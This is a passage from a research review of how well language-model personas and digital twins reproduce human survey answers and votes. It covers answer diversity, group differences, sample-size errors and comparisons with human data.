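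Five of the eight models followed their assigned traits closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9 between a persona's assigned level and its questionnaire score. These five also produced the largest gaps between personas assigned high and low levels of a trait. Xiao and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. It was at least 7.7 in all five models and was 13.7 in Qwen3-32B. In personality research, d is usually between 0.1 and 0.5 for differences between groups of people, and 2 counts as huge.

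That comparison makes the models look worse than they are. The human figures come from ordinary group differences, while the simulated groups are defined as high or low on the trait being measured. If we sort real people by their scores on a trait, and those scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a d of about 4.1 and the top and bottom tenths by about 8.5. By that standard, a "high extraversion" persona in Llama 3.1 8B, with a d of 7.8, resembles someone from roughly the most extraverted tenth of the population. Qwen3-32B's personas are more extreme.

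The size of d also depends on how similarly the personas in each group score. Scores can differ by at most 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so a d of 13.7 requires a standard deviation of no more than about 0.3 points within each group. Personas assigned the same level must therefore score nearly the same on that trait, even though they differ in age, country, politics and twenty-odd other ways.

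This explains how a model can score well on fidelity and badly on diversity. The correlation only measures whether high personas rank above neutral ones and neutral ones above low ones, and the most reliable way to achieve that ranking is to give every high persona a score near 5 and every low persona a score near 1. Ignoring the persona doesn't solve the problem, since MiniMax-M2-Her, which had the lowest fidelity (0.41) and a gap of only 1.1, was also the furthest from the human answers.

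### Independent agents with real profiles

The personas in *The Chameleon's Limit* were invented, and a model might do better with descriptions of real people. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built character cards for 2,414 Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey, using their demographics and answers to value questions. In each run, a model answered separately as 40 of these characters, each time choosing one of several reactions to a scenario. Özkan pooled the choices and compared them with the distribution the same model gave when prompted to estimate how the whole population would react.

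| | Model's estimate for the population | Pooled choices of 40 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular option | 36% | 69% |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.46 | 0.77 |

Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the top option's share was more than 15 percentage points higher among the characters than in the estimate. By this rule, 17 of the 20 runs (85 percent) collapsed. The runs covered only four scenarios, each with five random seeds, so they are far from 20 independent tests. The experiment gave a similar result with a second model, GLM-5.2.

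The 85 percent measures inconsistency within the model, because the baseline is the model's own estimate rather than the reactions of real Turks. Some of the gap may come from the estimate being too broad, since Özkan found that such estimates spread more widely than people's answers on survey questions with human data. But it would be unusual for 69 percent of a population to pick the same option if the choice were a matter of taste. In a further set of 16 scenarios, the characters also gave similar answers on matters of taste, with 96 percent choosing the same thing in one about food.

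Collapse was generally worse when the scenario had one sensible answer (correlation 0.55). Differences between segments of the population survived better when the choice involved a trade-off that depends on a person's budget or values. The average TV distance between segments was 0.37 in those scenarios and 0.11 in scenarios with one sensible answer. This is encouraging for questions about trade-offs, where a card contains information that bears directly on the choice.

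Adding detail to a persona can make the model's answers less accurate and less varied. When Özkan added backstories, accuracy on the survey questions fell by 10 to 11 points, equivalent to a TV distance about 0.10 higher. The standard deviation of the answers dropped from about half the human figure to between 20 and 37 percent of it. Özkan's explanation is that the instruction to play a character shifts the model into role-play. Varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 did not change the spread.

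### Why demographics give a model little to work with

Most simulated surveys use far thinner descriptions than these, usually some of age, sex, race, education, income and party. Hu and Collier's regressions showed that such traits predict many judgments poorly, and their persona prompts worked best when the traits in them were strongly correlated with the answers. The largest gains came on items where people often disagreed but only by a little (high entropy with a low standard deviation).

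Adding more traits to personas can't produce the right differences between them if those traits have little connection to the answer. In Murthy and colleagues' word–color test, random demographic personas added less variety than an unrelated sentence from an encyclopedia did.

Personas that always give the same answer also can't reproduce a small difference between groups. They either erase it or greatly exaggerate it, and both errors appear in the data.

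### Groups that are too alike and groups that are too different

Political groups provide the clearest evidence of exaggeration. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave several models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents and drew one answer per question. The models' gap between the parties was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, and their standard deviation within each party was 0.41 to 0.91 times the human value. Two samples of real people differed by less than 10 percent on both measures. The models' answers on different issues were also more strongly correlated than people's answers.

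GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme, with 2.23 times the human gap between parties and 0.41 times the human spread within them. Suppose party explains 10 percent of the variance in people's answers to a question. With GPT-6.1 Sol's ratios, party would explain about 77 percent of the variance in the simulated sample. The standard deviation of the whole sample would still be about 80 percent of the human figure, because the larger gap between parties makes up for most of the missing disagreement within each party. The model answered all of a persona's questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent than separate calls would.

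Models also exaggerate differences between countries, not only between American parties. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a simulated respondent's country predicted answers to the World Values Survey too strongly on nearly all of 32 combinations of question and country, for two Claude models and the larger of the Llama models. The result held when the researchers treated the answers as unordered categories, so it doesn't depend on how they numbered the options. A Pew Research Center test, which Smith (2026) describes in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, also found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate demographic differences.

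*Necessary for What?* (2026) found the opposite. Using a Pew panel and the International Social Survey Programme, it found that the median model's differences between groups were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. For three in ten differences, a researcher relying on the simulation would conclude that the groups were less than 5 percentage points apart. Among real differences of at least 20 points, the median model recovered 92 percent of those in circumstances but only 34 percent of those in attitudes. This makes sense if demographics determine circumstances more directly than attitudes. Someone's age, for example, is a much better guide to whether they have retired than to what they think about taxes.

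These findings disagree partly because the papers use different measures. *Necessary for What?* compares the sizes of the gaps between groups, while *When Synthetic Users Fail* mostly measures the share of variance that a trait explains, which also rises when people inside a group become more alike. Suppose a trait explains 10 percent of the variance among real people, and a simulation shrinks the gaps between groups to half their real size and the standard deviation inside groups to 30 percent of its real size. The trait then explains about 24 percent of the variance in the simulation, so the simulation understates group differences by the first measure and exaggerates them by the second.

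The choice of measure can't explain everything, because the party gaps themselves were too large in the latent-predisposition tests. The topic and the trait also matter. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on seven topics from health to values. Whether the models compressed or exaggerated group differences depended on the topic, and they rarely identified correctly which groups differed most. They exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some questions, and erased real differences in access to services and other daily experiences on others. That second failure seems to conflict with the finding that models do well on circumstances. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction developed for one model may fail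 for another.

Overall, the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The errors were larger for disadvantaged groups, including people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and racial and ethnic minorities.

The survey average is hard to beat when real groups are similar. If 52 percent of one group and 58 percent of another equally large group support a policy, guessing 55 for both is off by only 3 points. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the average comes from the human survey that the simulation is supposed to replace. A model could get every difference between groups right and still score worse than the average because all its answers were 10 points too high. *Population Fidelity* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring the average level and the pattern of differences separately. A baseline that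 ignored demographics matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of 164 combinations of model run and prompting method, and the pattern of differences was the models' weakest component in 159. The models were mostly accurate because their answers fell close to the middle of the survey.

The Baltimore survey of Bafna and colleagues is a partial exception, since GPT-4.1 predicted the differences between city and county residents very well. In three of the four group comparisons, the simulated respondents anticipated which questions would divide people and in which direction, but they failed to do so for ideology. In a pilot on an earlier survey, the model got the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. Liberals and conservatives in Baltimore differ by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations on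 these questions. A model that has learned how the two sides argue nationally could easily predict a divide that doesn't exist locally.

### Personas built from a person's own answers

Personas work best when the prompt includes someone's previous answers. Lee and Wang gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item questionnaire, and its answers had an entropy of 1.24 bits with no persona. When each simulated respondent's prompt contained a real person's word-for-word answers to a Big Five questionnaire, entropy rose to 2.01 bits, compared with 2.20 for the human panel. This closed about 80 percent of the gap, and the model again used the whole scale.

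The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain a demographic persona would have produced, because the baseline had no persona. It also covers only one model and one short questionnaire. The entropy is calculated from answers pooled across personas, so it can't show whether answers from any one persona would vary on repeated calls.

Lee and Wang also extended their test of correlations between questionnaires to 139 pairs. At the models' default temperatures, the simulated correlations agreed fairly well with the human ones (0.70 to 0.73 in three models), and 83 to 87 percent had the correct sign. A simulated population can therefore reproduce a good part of the correlations between traits without fine-tuning.

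The match was much weaker for individuals, with an average correlation of between 0.15 and 0.21 between a persona's score and the real person's score. If the personas vary almost as much as people but their scores hardly track those of the people they represent, most of the restored variation cannot reflect real differences between those people. Such a simulation might reproduce the overall distribution of answers while assigning them to the wrong people.

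The average correlation for Llama 3.1 70B rose to 0.42 when the prompt gave more information about each person, in the form of their answers to fourteen questionnaires. At that level, the personas' scores account for about 18 percent of the variance in people's scores (0.42 squared). Measurement error in the human scores lowers this figure, so the personas probably capture somewhat more of the variance in people's stable traits.

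The predicted correlations could also depend on which questionnaire's answers were in the prompt. Qwen 3.8 27B produced a correlation of +0.63 between empathy and conscientiousness when the prompt contained the empathy answers, and −0.41 when it contained the conscientiousness answers. Among people, the correlation between two scores is the same in either direction. Newer models weren't reliably better. The most recent of three Llama releases did worst on two of the three main measures.

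In Özkan's experiments, a card built from a person's answers to five value questions predicted the distribution of answers to ten other attitude questions better than demographics alone, by 0.036 in TV distance for GLM-5.2 and 0.029 for a Qwen model. The gains were small, though consistent across random seeds for Qwen. Responses to the reaction scenarios also collapsed with cards containing the same kind of information, so including a person's real answers in the prompt doesn't guarantee varied responses. Özkan cites a mega-study of digital twins, simulations of particular people from their survey records, in which the twins varied less than the humans on 154 of 164 outcomes.

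How well a persona works depends heavily on how relevant its details are to the question. Fröhling and colleagues describe several comparisons that suggest this. In one, by Hwang and colleagues, a person's three past opinions most similar to the target question worked as well as a long profile with demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. In another, by Park and colleagues, structured survey answers predicted people's responses about as well as long interviews did, while a profile with only age, gender, race and political ideology did much worse. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that adding irrelevant names or favorite colors lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with correct answers.

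Fröhling and colleagues propose that the benefit of a persona also depends on how much people disagree. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model's default is probably already correct, and extra attributes can only make it less accurate. If people are divided, predicting their answers requires information that distinguishes them. They designed a test with four national surveys from the United States and Germany and six models, choosing the attributes separately for each question. In earlier work on text labeling, however, persona prompts did better when human judgments were fairly consistent. Both could be true if personas can help most on divisive questions, but only when the chosen attributes explain the division.

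Including one relevant answer in a persona may not be enough. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gave the personas each person's real voting history and answer to one related attitude question. The models still didn't consistently reproduce the survey results, and the extra information sometimes made them less accurate. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the result is compatible with that of Lee and Wang, whose personas contained whole questionnaires.

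Researchers can build demographic personas from census tables for almost any country, but these richer personas, built from people's own answers, require an earlier survey. That survey must have sampled a representative group, kept individual records, and asked questions closely related to the new one. A polling company can meet these requirements when it adds questions to an existing panel. For a new topic or an unsurveyed population, the researcher would have to interview people first.

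## Simulated ratings compared with human surveys

The most direct test of a simulated survey is to compare its answers with those of the people it simulates.

### The first comparisons

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one option. The answers it favored were closest to those of liberal, college-educated Americans, but even that group's answers varied far more than the model's.

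In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model, personas based on 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas included each respondent's ideology and party. The model rated 16 groups, such as Muslims or the Republican Party, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). With 30 runs per person, this produced 3.6 million ratings.

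Every average simulated rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient test, because one standard deviation on a 100-point thermometer can easily cover 20 points. The order of the groups from coldest to warmest was also mostly right. The simulated ratings varied less than the human ratings, and far less for some racial and religious groups. The researchers calculated the spread from a single run per person, so averaging over the 30 runs can't explain this. The errors were larger within each party. For example, simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats do, and errors of this kind were 10 to 20 points.

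Bisbee and colleagues also used the respondents' traits to predict the human ratings and the simulated ratings in separate regressions. Between the two, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. The reversed signs matter more than the 48 percent because even small differences reach significance with thousands of respondents.

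The spread could also change with the same prompt. OpenAI updated the model in June 2023. When the researchers reran an April prompt in July, the coldest ratings were warmer than before and the warmest were somewhat cooler.

### Surveys with newer models

Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion piece on how well the simulated respondents replicate public opinion reports that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions.

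Pew also found exaggerated differences between groups. That is compatible with this near-unanimity, because personas that always give their group's most common answer can exaggerate a difference between groups or erase it.

Pew Research Center has a stake in this comparison because it interviews only real people and has ethical and scientific concerns about replacing them with AI. But its findings agree with those of researchers who have no such stake.

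Less common answers can almost disappear from simulated surveys. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* compares how often people and simulated respondents picked each option on questions that allowed several answers. The models systematically missed some options, including ones that more than 5 percent of people chose but fewer than 1 percent of simulated respondents did.

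### Thirty-seven models and 263 employees

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions in spring 2020 about their performance, their engagement at work and their attitudes to change. For each of 100 of these employees, a model received an 11-field profile, including age, role, industry and how much their employer was changing, and filled in the whole questionnaire in one call.

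The standard deviation of the median model's answers was 55 percent of the human figure on questions about performance and 47 percent on questions about engagement. Its variance was therefore about 30 and 22 percent of the human variance, respectively.

The researchers also measured within-respondent standard deviation, which is how much one respondent's answers vary across questions. It is low when someone answers nearly everything with a 3 or a 4. Within-persona spread, by contrast, measures variation in repeated answers to the same question. The researchers tried two remedies on six of the models. One was an instruction to use the full scale and answer with the natural variability of a real person, and the other was to include three real people's completed questionnaires in the prompt.

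| | Within-respondent SD | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.19 | 27% | 21% |
| All 37 models | 0.79 | 5% | 38% |
| Six models, ordinary prompt | 0.82 | 4% | 37% |
| Six models, instruction to vary | 0.99 | 10% | 32% |
| Six models, three human examples | 0.81 | 4% | 38% |

The instruction closed almost half of the gap in standard deviation but only about a quarter of the gap in endpoint answers. The ordinary prompt had already told the models to use the full scale, so the comparison may understate the effect of such wording. The correlations between questions matched the human ones slightly less well than before, which suggests that the added variety did not follow the human pattern.

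The Lithuanian examples had almost no effect. Answers from three people are too few to show a whole distribution, but they could have shown the models that people use the ends of a scale. In Lee and Wang's experiment, human answers in the prompt widened the range a lot, but those answers came from the person the model was simulating. The Lithuanian examples came from other people, and a model may ignore such answers while treating a person's own as facts about the character.

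Changing the temperature between 0 and 1.5 had no clear effect on how well the answers matched the human data overall. However, this test used only 30 respondents and three models whose temperature could be adjusted.

### One statement, repeated twenty times

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also ran 31 models 20 times for each of 30 employees. On the statement "I don't like changes", the employees' own answers had a standard deviation of 0.83. The 20 answers from a single persona had an average standard deviation of 0.21, and the standard deviation of the personas' average answers was 0.55. Together these give a total standard deviation of about 0.59, which corresponds to roughly half of the human variance. Most of the variance in the simulated answers came from differences between personas.

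A persona's average answer had almost no correlation (0.05) with the answer of the person it described. The persona's answer depended heavily on one detail in the profile, how relevant the person found the changes at their workplace. This detail had a correlation of −0.72 with the models' answers and −0.14 with people's answers. The models largely treated anyone who found the changes irrelevant as someone who dislikes change.

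On this statement, GPT-5.4 mini's answers barely varied. It answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs, though its mean of 1.99 was close to the human mean of 2.07. Gemini 3 Flash used all five options, and its personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.95, slightly higher than that of the human answers. But its answers also had no useful connection to those of the individual employees.

People who take the same questionnaire twice give similar answers, and on overall scores most of the models were about as consistent as people are. That consistency would be right for a simulation of one particular person, but an 11-field profile fits many people, who would disagree with one another.

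### A baseline without a language model

As a comparison, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian copula to the answers of the 163 employees outside the test group. It reproduces how often people choose each option and how their answers to different questions correlate, without using the questions' wording. They scored the copula and the language models from 0 to 1 on a mix of five properties, including the distribution of answers, the correlations and the differences between groups.

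| | Score |
|---|---|
| Real answers of the same 100 employees | 0.89 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Lowest-scoring language model | 0.59 |

Whether the copula or the best language model ranks higher depends on how much weight each property gets. With more weight on group differences and on the indirect effect between attitudes and performance, the best model leads by 0.80 to 0.70. The comparison is also unequal, because the copula needs 163 people who have answered these exact questions and the language model needs none. The comparison is therefore of little use for a new questionnaire that nobody has answered. But if a researcher already has a modest human sample, simple statistics can do about as well as the best of 37 models.

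Researchers with partial survey data can also use a model to predict the missing answers. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, hid some of each person's answers in two vehicle surveys and had three models predict them. Their baseline chose whichever answer was closest in meaning to one the person had already given. All three models beat this baseline in the survey on automated vehicles, but none did in the survey on light electric vehicles when only 20 percent of the answers were available. The automated vehicle data is public and may have been in the models' training text, which could explain some of the difference. The study mainly measured agreement with each person's hidden answers, so a good result would not guarantee a realistic spread of answers.

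### Twins of particular people

Digital twins usually start from much more information than 11 details. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the mega-study that Özkan cites, Peng and colleagues (2025) built them from people's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on both the people and their twins. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20, or 4 percent of the variance. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without the personal records, and they varied less than the people on almost every outcome.

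Human inconsistency can't explain a correlation that low. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.6, a perfect simulation of their stable opinions would still correlate with their answers at about 0.77 ($\sqrt{0.6}$).

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* summarizes five distortions that Peng and colleagues examined. Two bear directly on diversity: the personal records did too little to set the twins apart, and the twins tended to answer as a typical member of a group. The twins were also more rational than people, which would remove the variety that comes from different people making different mistakes. Finally, they were more accurate for people with high education and income, and more optimistic about technology and human behavior than people are.

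An earlier project reported much better results with twins of more than 1,000 people, built from interviews. The twins reached a relative accuracy of 85 percent on the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. Relative accuracy is the share of answers a twin gets right divided by the share the person repeats when retaking the survey. This measure can be high even for a collapsed simulation. Suppose 80 percent of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90 percent of the time. Twins that all answer yes would have a relative accuracy of 89 percent, with no variation at all. The interview-based twins may have captured much more of the variation, but relative accuracy alone can't establish that.

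Predicting individuals and simulating a population also require different amounts of spread. If a twin's answers correlate with people's at $r$, the guesses with the smallest average squared error have a standard deviation of only $r$ times the human one. At $r = 0.20$, these guesses have a fifth of the human spread, and their squared error is 96 percent of the human variance. Stretching them to the full human spread raises the error to $2 - 2r$ times the variance, or 160 percent, which is worse than the 100 percent from guessing the human average for everyone. Narrow answers therefore help predict what each person will say but misrepresent how a population divides. This conflict shrinks as $r$ rises.

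### Standard errors and sample sizes

A survey's standard error, which measures how far its average is likely to be from the population's, is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If simulated answers have half the human standard deviation, the standard error is also half what it should be. With 500 people and a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95 percent margin is 0.11 scale points on either side. With 500 simulated respondents and a standard deviation of 0.6, the margin is 0.05.

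Simulated respondents also cost almost nothing to add, so a researcher can make the standard error as small as they like, but this doesn't reduce errors that the respondents share. In the test behind Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points, while the usual margin of error for a 50/50 question would shrink from 4.4 points to 1.4. Repeating personas causes the same problem. If a persona always gives the same answer, 30 runs contain no more information than one, but the standard formula still divides the standard error by about 5.5.

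Repeating the whole study doesn't reveal the error either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research group's blog, describes a survey on plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues ran in three weekly waves, with human samples and with simulated respondents from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When the models first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, 86 percent of results were consistent between waves, compared with 87 percent for people and 59 percent when the models generated respondents in a single batch. Agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 in nearly every version. A sample with too little spread has an advantage in this kind of consistency test because its averages vary less by chance.

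Someone who uses simulated data to plan a human study will probably recruit too few people. Bisbee and colleagues illustrate this with the gap between how warmly Americans rate their own party and the other one. The gap averaged 47.4 points in 2012. It was 7.8 points larger in the 2016 and 2020 human data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and 12.5 points larger in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1.

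The number of people needed to detect a change is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{size of the change}}\right)^2$$

Based on the simulated ratings, a study would need 33 people for a 99 percent chance of detecting the change, compared with about 300 based on the human ratings. The simulated ratings' narrower spread reduces the required number by a factor of 3.8, and their exaggerated change reduces it by a further factor of 2.6. With 33 real people, the study would have less than a one in three chance of detecting the real change.

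### Effects that people don't show

Low diversity can also create relationships between answers. In the Lithuanian data, employees with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and engaged employees rated their performance higher. The indirect effect of attitude on performance, meaning the part that runs through engagement, was 0.16 in standardized units. The models got the direction right in 36 of 37 cases, but their median estimate was 0.42.

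Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven other paths on which the employees showed no significant indirect effect. The models' pooled answers showed a significant indirect effect on four of them. This count somewhat overstates the models' error, because the pooled sample had 3,673 simulated respondents, which makes significance easier to reach than with 263 people, and they all came from the same 100 profiles. For one of the four paths, the human estimate was 0.09, so there may be a real effect that the human sample was too small to confirm. When tested separately, with about 100 respondents each, the models still produced a median of two false effects out of seven.

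A loss of individual variation is enough to inflate indirect effects. Suppose three scores each have a variance of 1, with 0.4 from a common cause and 0.6 from influences unique to each, so that no score affects another. Each pair then correlates at 0.40, and the usual regression gives an indirect effect of 0.11. If a model keeps all of the common variance but only a quarter of the rest, each score's variance falls to 0.55, the correlations rise to 0.4/0.55, or 0.73, and the indirect effect rises to 0.31. The Lithuanian estimate grew by about the same proportion.

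In a simulated survey, the common cause could be how much a persona generally resembles a good employee. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė similarly suggest that a model reduces a profile to one quality, such as "hardworking", and applies it to every answer. In the models' answers, 67 percent of pairs of related subscales correlated too closely to count as measures of separate traits, compared with 33 percent in people's answers.

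The distorted relationships also predict real people's performance poorly. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on employees whose data were not used in the fitting. The regression explained 28 percent of the variance when fitted to human answers. When fitted to simulated answers, it did worse on average than guessing the mean for everyone, although four of the 37 language models matched the human result. Some of this failure may come from the models' average answers, which were about half a scale point too low, rather than from the relationships.

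### Averages and directions in pilot work

Simulated questionnaires are very cheap; Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė paid about $136 for 18,500 of them. Even though the spread of answers is wrong, a researcher could use them in pilot work to get a rough idea of how people will answer a question or the direction of an effect.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė support this use for finding the direction of effects, but not for calculating sample sizes or replacing human respondents. Besides the main indirect effect, all 37 models correctly gave managers higher overall scores than other employees. When the researchers changed only the role in a profile, the answers moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. So the models can get the size of a group difference about right, even though they often exaggerate such differences in political surveys.

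But these effects are familiar in research on organizations, and a pilot study is most useful when nobody knows the answer. The false indirect effects also weaken the case. Suppose a model detects every real effect but also reports an effect in two out of seven cases where none exists. A positive result would then raise the odds that an effect is real from even to 3.5 to 1. That could help someone choose which of several ideas to test first, but it can't replace the test.

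The accuracy of simulated averages also varies. GPT-4.1 ranked the questions in Bafna and colleagues' Baltimore survey by average answer fairly well, which could help a researcher spot questions that nearly everyone will agree with. Verasight's simulation was close on approval of President Trump, a heavily polled topic, but up to 12.8 points off on newer questions. Verasight concludes that digital twins are "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". A prediction may be enough when a researcher needs only an average on a familiar topic, but an existing poll will often provide the same number.

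A small human pilot is much safer than simulated ratings for planning a sample size. With 50 people, the estimated standard deviation will usually be within about 20 percent of the true one. In the Lithuanian study, the median model's standard deviation was about half the human figure, and adding more simulated respondents would not have corrected this error.

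## Simulated votes compared with voters and elections

An election produces one winner, so a small error in the simulated vote share can change the predicted result. The error can be large if each persona always votes the way most people with its traits do.

Suppose 40 percent of voters belong to a group that favors candidate A by 60 to 40, and the other 60 percent belong to a group that favors candidate B by 55 to 45. A's share is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.51. If every persona returns its group's majority choice, A gets all of the first group's votes and none of the second's, for a total of 40 percent. The simulation then shows A losing by 20 points instead of winning by two, even though it has the right leader in both groups.

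A small change in opinion can also make the simulated result jump. If A's support in the second group rises from 45 to 51 percent, A's true share rises from 51 to 54.6 percent, but the simulated share goes from 40 to 100. Any detail of the prompt that moves personas across the 50 percent mark has the same effect. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested 18 models on Americans' policy opinions and found that presenting the same facts about each person in a different order could move the overall result by ten points or more. Personas crossing the 50 percent mark may be part of the reason.

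Milder collapse is harder to notice. If the model only raises each group's odds to the fifth power, one group votes 88/12 for A and the other votes 73/27 for B. A's total is then 51.4 percent, which is almost exactly right even though both groups are far too united.

### Accurate voters, inaccurate groups

Averaging probabilities instead of counting votes removes the jump, as Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) point out in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*. If the model gives A a 60 percent chance with each persona in the first group and 45 percent with each in the second, the average is 51 percent, which is correct. But the probabilities have to be roughly accurate. If a model puts 99 percent on one candidate for every persona, averaging probabilities gives nearly the same result as counting votes.

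Qi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B vote as respondents to the American National Election Studies of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each profile listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and political attention. The models matched about 85 percent of individual votes, yet their vote shares for some groups were off by 10 points or more. Wrong votes cancel out in a group's vote share if they split evenly between the parties, but not if most of them favor one party. For example, if 15 of a group's 100 votes are wrong, with 13 wrongly going to the Democrat and 2 to the Republican, the group's Democratic share is 11 points too high.

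Running each voter several times and taking the majority didn't reduce these errors, because a mistake that occurs in every run survives the count. An instruction to be fair doubled the error for one group. Removing information sometimes worked better:

| Trait removed from the profile | Effect on group errors |
|---|---|
| Gender | Largest gender-group error down 42% (Claude) and 22% (Llama) |
| Education | Largest education-group error down 64% (Claude) |
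| Race | Average group error up by more than 40% |

None of these changes lowered individual accuracy. The models probably overstate how much men and women, or graduates and non-graduates, differ once their ideology is known. Race seems to help predict the vote in a way the rest of the profile doesn't.

### Students, city projects and 360 simulated voters

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, tested temperature and personas on the same participatory budgeting vote, a type of vote in which residents choose how to spend part of a city's budget. In an earlier online experiment, 180 university students had divided 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects in Zurich. Each project had a different combination of district, category (nature, culture or transport) and cost (5,000 or 10,000 francs). The researchers gave the same instructions to 180 simulated voters from GPT-4 Turbo and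 180 from LLaMA-2 70B. Both models are now several generations old.

The four ballot formats were approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points, and ranking a top five. The students' collective rankings of the projects were similar across formats, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. (Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of projects, 0 when they agree on half of them, and −1 when they agree on none.) When voters could approve any number, students chose between 2 and 24 projects, while GPT-4 usually chose about five.

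The order of the list also affected the models' votes. When the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its original one. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing only the projects' ID numbers moved some of its least popular projects towards the top. Neither model simply favored the first items. The students all saw the same order, so the experiment can't show how much order would have affected them.

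The personas came from the students' survey answers about their district, preferred category and how much cost mattered to them. The first two rows of the table show the overlap between a student's ballot and the matching simulated one, measured as the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one.

| | GPT-4 Turbo | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot overlap, no persona | 0.18 | 0.14 |
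| Ballot overlap, with persona | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Tau with students' ranking, no persona | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Tau with students' ranking, with persona | 0.54 | 0.12 |

Choosing five projects at random would give an overlap of about 0.13, so LLaMA-2 without personas was barely better than chance. Personas clearly helped GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4 favored transport projects, especially bicycle ones, perhaps because the prompt described every voter as a university student. With personas, its votes spread across more kinds of project but matched the persona descriptions too closely. The human students gave only about half their votes to their own district or favorite category, while GPT-4's personas gave a larger share.

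Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the average distance between two ballots (one minus their overlap) from 0.44 to 0.67. On five-project ballots, this means two simulated voters shared about 2.5 projects instead of about 3.6. Temperature had a much larger effect here than in the survey sweeps, probably because each choice on a ballot affects the next, as in the business experiments. At still higher temperatures, the ballots were about as diverse as the students'.

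The extra variety made the ballots look more like a real electorate's, but it didn't improve agreement with the students' ranking (tau went from 0.39 to 0.37). Random noise largely cancels over 180 ballots, so it can make individual voters differ without much changing which projects win.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich experiment with current models. The nearest equivalent is *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), which used somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It compared simulated and human votes in a real budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau and in three US presidential elections. Simulated choices matched individual voters' choices 84.5 percent of the time in the US elections, which had two options. On the paper's pairwise measure, they matched only 5.7 percent of the time in the actual Aarau vote and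 28 percent in a hypothetical vote held beforehand.

The collective results matched much better, at about 70 percent under two counting rules that give groups of voters a proportional say in the budget. As in Zurich, some individual errors must have canceled out. A conventional neural network trained on the same traits did slightly better than the language models. Majumdar and colleagues did not vary temperature as part of their design, so the trade-off Yang and colleagues found remains untested on newer models.

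### Personas that a model fills in

Census data give a persona only a few traits. A common remedy is to have a language model write the rest, in the hope of a more varied population. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this on the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, with 1,000 personas per state and six open models. They compared four levels of detail:

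- age, sex, race and state, taken from census data
- added objective traits, such as income and occupation, which the model picked from fixed lists
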